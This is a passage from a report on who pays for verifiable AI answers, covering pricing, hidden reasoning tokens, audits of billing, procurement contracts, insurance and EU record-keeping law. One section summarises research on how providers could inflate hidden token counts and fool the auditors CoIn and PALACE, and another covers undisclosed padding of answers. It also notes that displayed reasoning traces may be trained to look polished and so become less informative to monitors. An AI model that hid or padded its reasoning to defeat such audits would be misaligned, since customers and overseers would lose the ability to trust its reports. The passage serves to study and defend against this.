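Clicks and votes don't show how much people would pay for better evidence. The closest figures come from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of what people would pay for AI agents in different parts of life. The median was $8.99 a month for workplace and professional support, $5 for physical health and personal finance, and $3 for travel. The extra $3.99 for work, compared with health and finance, would pay for 285 web searches at Google's price, but these figures don't indicate that people would want to spend it on sources.

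People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something, but trust was not significantly associated with how much they would pay. Links increase trust even when they are broken, so adding them might turn some people into paying customers without improving the answers. This is speculative because the survey measured general trust in AI and did not test whether raising it would change what people pay.

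*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses a more reliable method that involves real money. Participants receive a fixed sum and bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that pays 50 cents if they succeed. A computer then draws a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much pays the drawn price and uses the tool. Because the bid determines whether participants get the tool but doesn't change its price, they do best by bidding what the tool is worth to them.

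Nobody seems to have used this method to price citations, explanations or certified answers. An experiment could have people bid on the same tool without links to sources, with links of unknown quality, and with links that an independent tester had checked. The second bid minus the first would measure what people will pay for the appearance of support, and the third minus the second would measure what they will pay for assurance that the support is real.

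Professionals might bid more for checked links because their mistakes are more expensive. The SciArena and ResearchQA judges were more discerning than LMArena's voters, but they answered different questions and could open the sources as part of the task, so expertise may not explain the difference. The person using the tool may also not be the one who benefits most from the links. The clerk would bid for the time they save her, while her employer would bid to prevent a $4,000 mistake.

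## Who pays: prices, subscription tiers and what sellers withhold

The clerk and her employer may gain from a better citation, but the seller decides whether to supply it. That decision depends partly on pass-through, the share of an extra cost that the seller passes on to buyers through higher prices.

Suppose a company with no competitors can sell 10 − *p* million insurance emails a month at a price of *p* cents, and each email costs it 2 cents. Its most profitable price is 6 cents, which earns it $160,000 a month. Adding a 1.4-cent web search to every email raises its cost to 3.4 cents. If buyers don't value the search, the most profitable price rises to only 6.7 cents, so the company passes on half of the added cost. Its profit falls by about $51,000 a month, and its buyers lose about $26,000. If every buyer thinks the search is worth 1.4 cents, the company can raise its price by the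 full 1.4 cents without loss to itself or its buyers.

Competition can raise or lower the share of the cost that sellers pass on to buyers. If many sellers charge prices close to their costs and all have to add the search, the price rises by about 1.4 cents and buyers pay for it. If only one seller adds it and buyers can't see the difference, that seller can't raise its price and bears the whole cost.

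### Metered, flat and free

How a seller charges determines who pays first. For example, if a user gets 400 answers a month, each with one search at Google's price, the searches cost $5.60. On a metered interface, the application company pays that amount. On a flat $20 subscription, the seller pays it, using up 28% of its revenue from that user. Axios reports that low-cost consumer subscriptions are among the most heavily subsidized, so investors may be paying part of the bill.

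A subscription seller can also recover the cost by lowering usage limits, which users find harder to compare than prices. According to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026), OpenAI mistakenly undercounted most subscribers' usage in the week it launched GPT-6.2. After the correction, those subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on the cheaper Sol. OpenAI didn't charge them for the uncounted usage. But a seller could tighten limits similarly to pay for more searches, or keep the limits the same and drop the searches, without changing the advertised price.

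With a free service, the provider bears the whole cost unless someone else pays. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. One search a week for each of them would be worth

1,200,000,000 × $0.014 = $16.8 million a week

at Google's list price, or about 73 cents per user per year. OpenAI's own cost would probably be lower, because the list price includes Google's margin and a large company can negotiate a discount or build its own index.

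FeedBagel's *ChatGPT Subscription Plans* notes that OpenAI has tested advertisements on ChatGPT's free plan and its $8 Go plan. On the free tier of its developer interface, Google charges nothing for Gemini 3.7 Flash's tokens, but in exchange it uses customers' content to improve its products. That tier also lacks grounding with Google Search. Paying customers get the search, and Google doesn't use their content to improve its products. A developer on the free tier can therefore generate the clerk's email at no charge but can't use Google's search tool to support it.

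### What each plan includes

ChatGPT's plans give users some sources at every price but reserve audit records for the largest customers.

| ChatGPT plan | Price per user per month | Deep research, with cited reports | Exportable compliance logs | Use and retention of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | No | OpenAI may train on it unless the user opts out |
| Business, Standard seat | $20–25 | Yes | No | No training; zero retention not available |
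| Business, Premium seat | $100–125 | Yes, with higher usage limits | No | No training; zero retention not available |
| Enterprise | By contract | Yes | Yes | No training by default; zero retention by contract |

The entries for the free plan come from OpenAI's comparison of its plans, which also lists the compliance logs as missing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT pricing* showed in February 2026 that the Business plan lacked them too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* describes the Premium seat, added later, as the same access with five times the usage. A small insurer that pays five times as much per clerk therefore gets more answers without a better record of them.

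The logs are substantial. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes log files that customers can export within minutes and that OpenAI calls immutable. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* also lists central control over members and reports on their usage.

Price discrimination is probably part of the reason a $125 seat lacks these logs. Banks and insurers need records more than a small shop does and can pay more, so a seller earns more by keeping logs in the plan it prices customer by customer. Support may be another part, because connecting the logs to a customer's own systems takes staff. Storage costs too little to explain the omission. At the rates used earlier, storing the records of 1,000 emails costs about a quarter of a cent a month.

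This arrangement leaves gaps even inside large companies. Axios cites figures from Ramp, which tracks business expenses, showing that 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal plans. If a clerk drafts claims emails on her own subscription, her employer has no compliance log of them, whatever plan it has bought for other staff.

So sellers include links to sources as a basic feature of these assistants but charge extra for a record that could settle a dispute. The customer who receives the clerk's email can't buy that upgrade herself, so she depends on the insurer having bought it.

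### Products sold on their sources

Some professional tools charge directly for checkable sources. The head of product for CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' assistant for lawyers and tax professionals, said the product "needs to cite its work" to be trustworthy (Anthropic, 2025). Thomson Reuters found its own citation system very hard to build and maintain, so it turned to Anthropic's.

Any rival can buy the same citation feature at ordinary token prices, so the links alone probably don't explain any premium CoCounsel can charge over a general assistant. Thomson Reuters also owns Westlaw, a database of cases and commentary that a rival can't copy, and a subscription to a legal research tool bundles the links with the database. Access to licensed material helps readers check claims, because a citation is little use if they can't open the page. But access doesn't ensure that the source supports the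 claim, and the specialist legal tools in the study that Yuvaraj cites still made frequent errors.

The sellers' evidence is thin. In the same announcement, Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, reported that Anthropic's feature cut invented sources and formatting problems from 10% to zero and increased references per response by 20%. Endex did not publish the test. Anthropic reported that, in an internal evaluation, the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most custom systems.

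A high price could still be worth paying. If links to the exact passage save a lawyer two minutes on each of 25 citations, and her time costs $200 an hour, they save about $167 on one research task. Generating the quotations costs the seller almost nothing, so it can base its price on what the lawyer saves. A seller would have to offer the same database with and without the links to find out whether buyers are paying for the links or for access to the database. Hospitals have the same difficulty when one subscription to a medical research tool covers both the journals and the citations.

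### Costs moved to readers and publishers

A seller can also avoid the cost of evidence by leaving readers to find it. If the insurance assistant skips the search for the state's payment deadline, its maker saves 1.4 cents, but the clerk's employer loses 50 cents if she then spends a minute looking for the deadline herself. Even for a free user whose time is worth $5 an hour, the search would be worth its list price if it saved ten seconds.

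In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, publishers lost about 0.23 visits for each search with an AI summary. If a visit earns a site two cents in advertising, which is only an assumption, the sites lose about half a cent per search. That is a third of the 1.4 cents that Google charges a developer for a search, a fee that goes to Google and not to the sites.

It is unknown whether the loss is the same for searches made through a developer's product. A site with a licensing deal may recover some of the loss, but a site gets neither a visit nor credit when a model reads its page without citing it. The loss could eventually make answers harder to check. If a local news site that explains state insurance rules goes behind a paywall, the assistant may no longer be able to read it, and the clerk may not be able to open the link.

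### Hidden reasoning on the bill

Developers that sell reasoning by the token usually don't show it to the buyer. A sample bill in OpenAI's developer guide lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer can read only the other 162, or 14% of the total. OpenAI provides a summary of the reasoning on request, but may require an organization to verify its identity first. If the reasoning uses up the customer's token limit, the customer can pay for it and get no answer.

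Anthropic's guide *Thinking* says that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model. Newer Claude models omit this summary by default, which lets the answer start sooner but doesn't reduce the bill. Claude may refuse if a customer asks it to put its internal reasoning in the answer instead.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for hiding traces. Rivals could train similar models on them, attackers could use them to find ways around safety measures, and they might reveal private information about users. The first is commercially the strongest, because a trace contains the steps that led to the answer as well as the answer, and a rival could buy thousands of traces at list price. Hiding traces can also help monitoring. A developer that shows them to customers has a reason to train them to look polished,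 which could make them less informative about what the model is doing.

The clerk's problem remains despite these reasons. If the model compared two deductibles and chose the wrong one, a summary might leave out the comparison. Anthropic also sends customers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they return unchanged in later turns so that the model can continue. An insurer could keep this copy as a record of how the model reached its answer, but would need Anthropic to decrypt it.

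Buyers who want the whole trace can run an open-weight model themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best of these models three points behind the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of its price. These models are only partly open, because none of the 16 notable releases Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data.

### Counting tokens nobody can see

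Customers who can't see a model's reasoning can't easily count the tokens in it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes token inflation, where a provider adds hidden tokens that don't improve the answer, from call inflation, where it adds hidden calls to models or tools. Researchers have since tried to detect both kinds without seeing the trace.

In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits to the hidden trace using hashes of its parts, and an outside auditor examines a sample. Models then score how well the tokens in a sampled block match the block, and how well the block matches the answer. The method detected inflation with a success rate of up to 94.7%. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) presents PALACE, which uses the question and answer to predict how long the reasoning should have been, and flags bills that are far from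 the prediction.

Hoque and colleagues defeated both CoIn and PALACE. Copying the whole trace several times raised CoIn's token count by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would increase a $100 bill to $1,569. PALACE was easy to mislead because it predicts length from the answer, which the provider writes. Adding the word "boxed" to the end of an answer raised the predicted length by 82 tokens on average, and rewriting the answer in a longer style raised it by 30%.

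Showing customers the reasoning wouldn't fully solve the problem. The same text can be divided into tokens in several ways, so "deductible" might be one token or three. Hoque and colleagues used this ambiguity to overstate the token count by 51% without a statistical test flagging it. They attribute all of these failures to auditors relying on evidence from the company they are auditing. Their experiments show that a dishonest provider could do this, but don't show that any major provider does.

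Honest mistakes are a more immediate concern. In July 2026, a customer who runs chess games between language models reported in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that one four-character move had used 21,064 reasoning tokens, but that OpenAI had billed 466,818 output tokens. Over two days, the customer paid about $320 for output that should have cost about $36. Other users reproduced the discrepancy. The customer found that the billed output was close to

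visible tokens + *R* × (*k* + 3) / 2,

where *R* is the number of reasoning tokens and *k* is the number of blocks, of about 512 tokens each, in which the model returned them. The software seemed to add the running total again after each block. If the clerk's email had 4,000 reasoning tokens in eight blocks and 500 visible tokens, the customer would pay for 22,500 output tokens instead of 4,500. At Flash's prices, the email would cost 8.5 cents instead of 1.8.

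The formula also fits a more expensive case. In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, another user reports a charge of $250 for 16 million output tokens on one math question, although the reasoning had stopped at 128,000. Those 128,000 tokens would fill 250 blocks, for which the formula gives 16.2 million. OpenAI staff escalated the first report, but the last post in the thread was still a request for an update from them.

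The chess customer could find the discrepancy because OpenAI's response listed the reasoning tokens separately and a chess move is very short. A customer who sees only a total has much less information for checking a bill. Even detailed records from the seller can be wrong. In *Incorrect cost data in Costs API exports* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged errors in the cost data that customers had exported over four days in November.

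Per-token billing can also reward longer visible answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) demonstrates five ways a provider could lengthen answers without telling customers, such as adding a hidden instruction or retraining the model. The milder versions sounded more natural. If a provider made the clerk's email 50% longer, it would earn an extra tenth of a cent. Reading the additional 190 words would take her about 47 seconds and cost her employer 39 cents.

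Bills can be made easier to check without slowing the service much. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the customer's software, the company that routes the request and the model provider each sign records of the same call. An auditor can then match every call the provider accepted to one charge and detect a receipt that was billed twice. With signed receipts, the system had 94% to 107% of the throughput of an ordinary service and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. A signed receipt can still contain a false token count. To rule that out, the provider needs secure hardware or a cryptographic proof, which it can prepare later if someone asks for an audit.

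### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers withhold more than reasoning traces. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average of 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Without IBM, the average would have been about 35.

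The highest scores in the index's first edition, in 2023, were only 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Average disclosure scores rose by 21 points to 58 in 2024, then fell by 18 to 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Mistral dropped from 55 to 18.

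Part of the decline comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so its average isn't strictly comparable with the previous one. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including Anthropic and Mistral, whose reports the index team prepared. A company that doesn't cooperate may lose points because the team missed information it had published somewhere obscure.

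The index also doesn't measure how verifiable an answer is. A company could score well by describing its training data in detail and still sell an assistant whose citations don't support its claims. A complete log of one email would help the clerk more than an account of how the developer trained the model.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more than the rest. Their scores for disclosing the data, labor and computing behind their models were about five times those of companies that sell partly or wholly to consumers. Business buyers may be demanding more information, but with only four companies in the group, IBM's high score could account for much of the gap. The large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The index suggests that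 these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

### Cheaper tokens and cheaper tasks

Falling token prices make most kinds of evidence cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-range version by 20% and left that of the most powerful one unchanged. On Luna, 4,000 tokens of reasoning now cost about half a cent, down from 2.4 cents.

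Search fees haven't fallen with them, so a search now makes up more of the price of a sourced answer.

| The clerk's email on GPT-5.6 Luna | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Email without a search | $0.0040 | $0.0008 |
| One search, with 6,000 tokens of results | $0.0160 | $0.0112 |
| Search as a multiple of the email | 4 | 14 |

The search costs 30% less than before, but a seller that skips it can now offer the email at a fifteenth of the price with the search, instead of a fifth. Whether that matters depends on what buyers compare. Axios reports that customers have become much more interested in price, and that newer models use far more tokens on long, multi-step tasks. A lower price per token can still mean a higher bill on these tasks, and cutting searches or reasoning is an easy way to reduce it.

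A developer can also raise its token price while making answers shorter. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.5 API Costs Doubled, But Real Bills Are Up 49-92%* reports OpenRouter data on customers who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The list price doubled, but bills rose by less because the new model wrote shorter responses. If length explains the whole difference, customers paid for 4% to 25% fewer tokens. The data don't show whether the model cut only padding or also left out details the user needed, such as an exception in a policy.

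Writing the email without a search saves 1.1 cents on Luna, so a buyer who measures the cost per task will favor leaving the search out. If the buyer instead measures the cost per checked answer, the search is worth buying when it saves the clerk at least a second and a half.

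## What large buyers and insurers demand in contracts

A company or public agency that buys millions of answers can work out what a checked answer costs. Unlike a single user, it can also reject bids without sources or logs, test the product before and after signing, and refuse to pay if the product falls short. When every bidder has to supply the same evidence, none can undercut the others by leaving it out, and the buyer pays most of the cost through the contract price.

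Testing is a large buyer's biggest advantage. Suppose the clerk's employer writes 20 test claims that reliably lead the model to draft the wrong deductible. The careful seller from the earlier example catches 80% of errors and the careless one 20%, so the careful seller would let through about 4 wrong drafts and the careless one about 16. If the employer rejects any seller that lets through more than 10, it will misjudge either seller less than 0.3% of the time. Having a supervisor check the 20 drafts costs $100. An ordinary customer learns far less from one email, because even the careless seller sends out only 16 wrong emails in 10,000.

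A buyer can also ask for evidence without ending up with it. Many tenders score price by dividing the lowest bid by the bid in question. Suppose an assistant with poor logs costs $800,000 and scores 3 out of 10 for traceability, while one with good logs costs $1 million and scores 9. If traceability has a weight of *w* and price has the rest, the totals are

poor logs: (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 0.3

good logs: (1 − *w*) × 0.8 + *w* × 0.9.

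The assistant with good logs wins only if traceability carries more than 25% of the marks. An agency could call traceability a priority, give it 20% of the marks and still buy the cheaper product. A minimum traceability score of 5 would exclude that product at any weighting. A tender's weights and minimum scores are therefore better evidence of demand than its stated aims, and the signed contract is better evidence than the tender.

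### US federal contracts

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality in new contracts for language models, except for national security systems. At a minimum, agencies must ask the seller for its acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. A model card usually lists known risks and benchmark scores. It can help an agency choose between models, but it can't help anyone check a specific claim in an output, such as the deductible stated in an email.

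The memo makes evidence about individual answers optional and doesn't require a log of each one. An agency may ask for features that make a model cite its sources or show where an output came from. It may also ask how the model scores on ambiguous questions and what a reseller has changed. Agencies may use these disclosures to compare bids only if the tender includes them among its criteria.

The memo tells agencies to make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. But it also tells them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, and it accepts that a reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. It leaves the contract to specify who pays for the evidence. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

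Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. In May, about two months after the deadline, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its guidance for carrying out the memo. This is only one department, and updated rules don't show whether its staff then chose products with better evidence.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, first proposed going much further. The March draft of its contract clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required AI systems to

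- summarize the steps between the question and the answer,
- explain why the system sent a request to one model instead of another,
- identify every source, with a direct link and the relevant excerpt, and
- give the government tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processed its data.

These duties would have cost little per answer. The clerk's email with one web search costs 1.66 cents. A 200-token summary of the steps would add less than a tenth of a cent, and the log described earlier would add about half a cent, bringing the total to 2.2 cents, or 8.5 times the base price. An agency with 10 million emails a month would pay about $200,000 a month more than at the base price, which is less per email than the cost of two and a half seconds of a clerk's time.

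GSA revised the draft in June and issued a final clause that took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated tests of a model's truthfulness and suspend its use at any time. Will doesn't mention the source links or the summaries of steps, so it's unclear whether GSA kept them. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that once the clause is in a contract, it binds the seller and overrides any conflicting terms of service.

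The right to test may be more useful to a buyer than the right to documents, because the seller can't choose a measure that favors its product. Under the March draft, GSA could also keep its test questions secret, so sellers couldn't tune their products to them.

Sellers also have to tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes outputs less truthful or weakens safeguards, but they can report only the changes they detect. If a new model is more accurate but cites its sources less reliably, as Oumi found with Google's AI Overviews, a seller that tracks only accuracy won't detect a decline to report.

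A buyer can catch such a change by running the old and new models side by side. The March draft asked sellers to make reasonable efforts to allow this for 30 days before replacing a major version and 15 days for a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy GSA's combination of advance notice, early access and buyer-run tests, but warns that they may lack GSA's bargaining power. A small insurer on a standard plan probably has to accept whatever notice the seller offers.

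Under the final clause, if the government ends a contract for cause, the seller's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the affected order. If an agency pays $5 per email for 10,000 emails a month, a year's order is worth $600,000 and the cap is $150,000. The careless seller in the earlier example saves $216,000 a year, so this liability alone would not make carelessness unprofitable. Losing the order might, because termination after three months would cost the seller $450,000 in revenue.

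GSA softened the clause after industry objected. The June revision added a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties and a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), a contractors' association, then asked for lighter compliance burdens and a phased start. Some industry objections had little to do with giving buyers evidence for an answer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the neutrality principles.

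The clause generally doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI only on its own systems. For example, if a company handles claims for a federal program and its clerks draft emails with an assistant that the government never uses, the agency might have no contractual right to the assistant's logs unless the assistant processes government data.

### European clauses and British guidance

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is an optional template for public buyers in the EU. If a buyer puts the clauses in its contract, they bind the seller like any other term. The template is a working document and doesn't represent the Commission's official position. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes two versions, one for systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and one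 for all other AI systems.

The high-risk version largely follows the Act's requirements, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. Those include automatic logging, technical documentation and human oversight. Once the Act's duties apply, a buyer of a high-risk system would get much of this evidence by law anyway, but the clauses let the buyer demand it under the contract, without waiting for a regulator.

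The EU model clauses add more for systems outside the high-risk category, but the lighter version for those systems has gaps. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticizes what appears to be the 2023 text because it has no default terms on quality management, corrective action or audits, so buyers have to know enough to add them. An assistant that only drafts emails about property claims would probably be outside the high-risk category, since the Act's high-risk list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not property insurance.

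The clauses also leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract. If a city asks for an audit right without saying who pays for the audit, the right may be too expensive to use. For example, a city would probably never order a $20,000 audit under a contract worth $50,000 a year.

British guidance also mixes advice and obligation. Guidelines from 2020 told departments to avoid "black box" algorithms when buying AI. A procurement policy note reissued in February 2025 suggests asking bidders whether their services use AI, but the answers are for information and are not scored.

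Departments themselves have a firmer duty. Central government policy requires them to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by January. The low number suggests that a duty is easy to neglect when no penalty or withheld payment enforces it.

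### What companies bought

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (20 November 2026) gives evidence of what companies choose when they buy for themselves. The committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that American businesses are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the main repository for open models.

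Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and 250,000 summaries of support cases and calls every day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If each summary took 5,000 input and 300 output tokens, it would cost about half a cent at Gemini 3.7 Flash's prices. A 90% discount, the most one might expect based on the TechRadar headline *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper*, would save about $1,100 a day on the summaries, or $400,000 a year. Airbnb runs the models on US servers, so its actual saving depends on the cost of computing and may be quite different.

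The same $1,100 would pay for a two-minute human check of about one summary in 230. A company that uses a cheaper model can therefore spend the savings on checking.

The evidence doesn't fully support cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery's claim in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to lower their initial costs. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to DoorDash's AI lab, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both outperformed the Anthropic models it had used before and cost less. A buyer offered a better product at a lower price doesn't have to decide how much evidence is worth. The committees also chose only three companies, and their two Republican chairmen wanted to warn against Chinese models.

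A downloaded model can be easier to check than a rented one. The buyer can run it on its own servers, keep the full reasoning trace, record every document the model opens, and rerun an old query on exactly the same version, all without the developer's permission. A company that switched from a closed American model to an open Chinese one to save money could have better records as a result, although it would have to build and maintain the logging itself. Even good logs would not reveal a weakness that someone had trained into the model.

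These advantages may not reach the customers of the company that downloads the model. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere could inspect that model's weights, but its customers and the public didn't know which model it was until an independent developer identified it. The two committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components behind a product, which would be an easy way to give customers this information.

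The case also shows that spending data can miss demand. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer, so a survey of payments to AI companies would have missed their use of Chinese models. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one might take six months. A company can demand better evidence more credibly if it can switch models quickly.

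### How insurance could reward records

A liability insurer also cares about verifiability because it pays when the answers are wrong. Suppose two companies each send 120,000 claims emails a year, two in every thousand drafts contain an error, and each uncaught error causes a $4,000 loss. The first company catches 80% of its errors and the second catches 20%. If premiums are 1.25 times expected claims and half the market is as careful as the first company, the two would pay the following premiums.

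| Company | Expected claims per year | Premium if the insurer can't tell them apart | Premium if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | $192,000 | $600,000 | $240,000 |
| Catches 20% of errors | $768,000 | $600,000 | $960,000 |

The first company would save $360,000 a year in premiums by proving that it took care. If it paid an engineer $180,000 to maintain the logs and an auditor $50,000 to examine them, its net saving would be $130,000. A company with a tenth of the emails would save only $36,000 in premiums, but it might have to pay the engineer and the auditor nearly as much as the first company does. Discounts for good records could favor large companies unless suppliers provide ready-made logs.

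Without such discounts, insurance can lead a company to check less. In the earlier model, a company that bears all its losses catches 80% of errors. If it buys a policy with a $1,000 deductible for each $4,000 error, at a premium that doesn't depend on how carefully it checks, it bears a quarter of the harm and catches only 20%. The insurer can prevent this by tying the premium to the company's checks or by requiring them as a condition of cover, and in either case it needs records.

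Excluding AI from coverage is a blunter approach. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so the exclusions would matter little for an error such as a wrong deductible. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and similar policies that applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. An exclusion that broad applies whether a company has perfect logs or none. The company still has a reason to avoid errors, because it would have to pay for them, but the exclusion doesn't reward it for being able to prove its care.

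Dedicated AI insurance policies depend more on evidence. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. To claim under such a policy, a company needs comparable test results from before and after the policy began. A policy based on accuracy alone would not pay if only the citations got worse.

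The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, combines insurance with certification of AI agents under a standard called AIUC-1, which includes logging model activity and repeated outside testing. Buyers can rely on the certificate instead of each running the same tests, which makes it particularly useful to small companies.

A certificate justifies a lower premium only if certified companies have fewer losses, and insurers need data from many policies to establish that. If 2% of uncertified companies and 1% of certified ones had a serious claim each year, an insurer would need about 2,300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. Until insurers have that much data, they have to base any discount for logs or certificates largely on judgment.

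A company that promises to keep records or have people review answers may lose its insurance cover if it breaks the promise. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber insurance policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. If the clerk's employer told its liability insurer that a supervisor reviewed every email about an amended policy, the log could later show that nobody had reviewed the one with the wrong deductible.

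## Laws and courts: duties to keep records and the price of errors

A policyholder who is given the wrong deductible has no say in the contracts between her insurer, the maker of its AI assistant and the model's developer. The law can protect her by requiring companies to keep evidence, such as logs, whether or not anything goes wrong. It can also make companies pay for the harm an error causes and let them decide how much evidence is worth keeping.

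The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in 1984. Liability uses what a seller knows about its own product, but it works badly when victims can't prove who caused the harm, when the harm is too small to sue over or when the seller can't pay. The first two problems may both apply to a $4,000 mistake in an email. In the earlier model of how much checking a seller does, a seller that pays for all the harm catches 80% of errors. If only one affected customer in ten sues and wins, the seller pays for a tenth of the harm and catches 8%. A compulsory log that let three in ten win would raise that to 24%, so a rule about records can strengthen liability as well as substitute for it.

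### What the EU makes companies log and mark

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or price life and health insurance. *Article 12* (European Commission) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor how the system works in use.

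The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. That log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, companies have more discretion over what to log. A health insurer might log that its pricing system returned a premium at 10:14, but not which version of the customer's file the system had read. Technical standards and regulators will determine whether such a log meets the Act's general requirement for traceability.

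Both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets this duty for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets it for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may have to be longer. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is short for an insurance dispute. For the company with 10 million emails a month, keeping logs for two years instead would raise its plain storage bill from $24 to $96 a month.

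The duty to mark AI-generated content is much broader, because it doesn't depend on risk. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that AI made or altered them. European Commission guidelines exclude source code and very short strings of text, among other outputs. If the clerk worked in the EU, the duty would probably cover her email.

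A code of practice from June 2026 describes how to comply. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code has since received a formal finding of adequacy. Following the code doesn't guarantee that a regulator will accept a company's marks, because the Act gives these codes no presumption of conformity.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The logging duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed it shortly before most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect.

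| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and other duties for listed high-risk uses, such as pricing health insurance | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marks from generators new to the market | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Marks from generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

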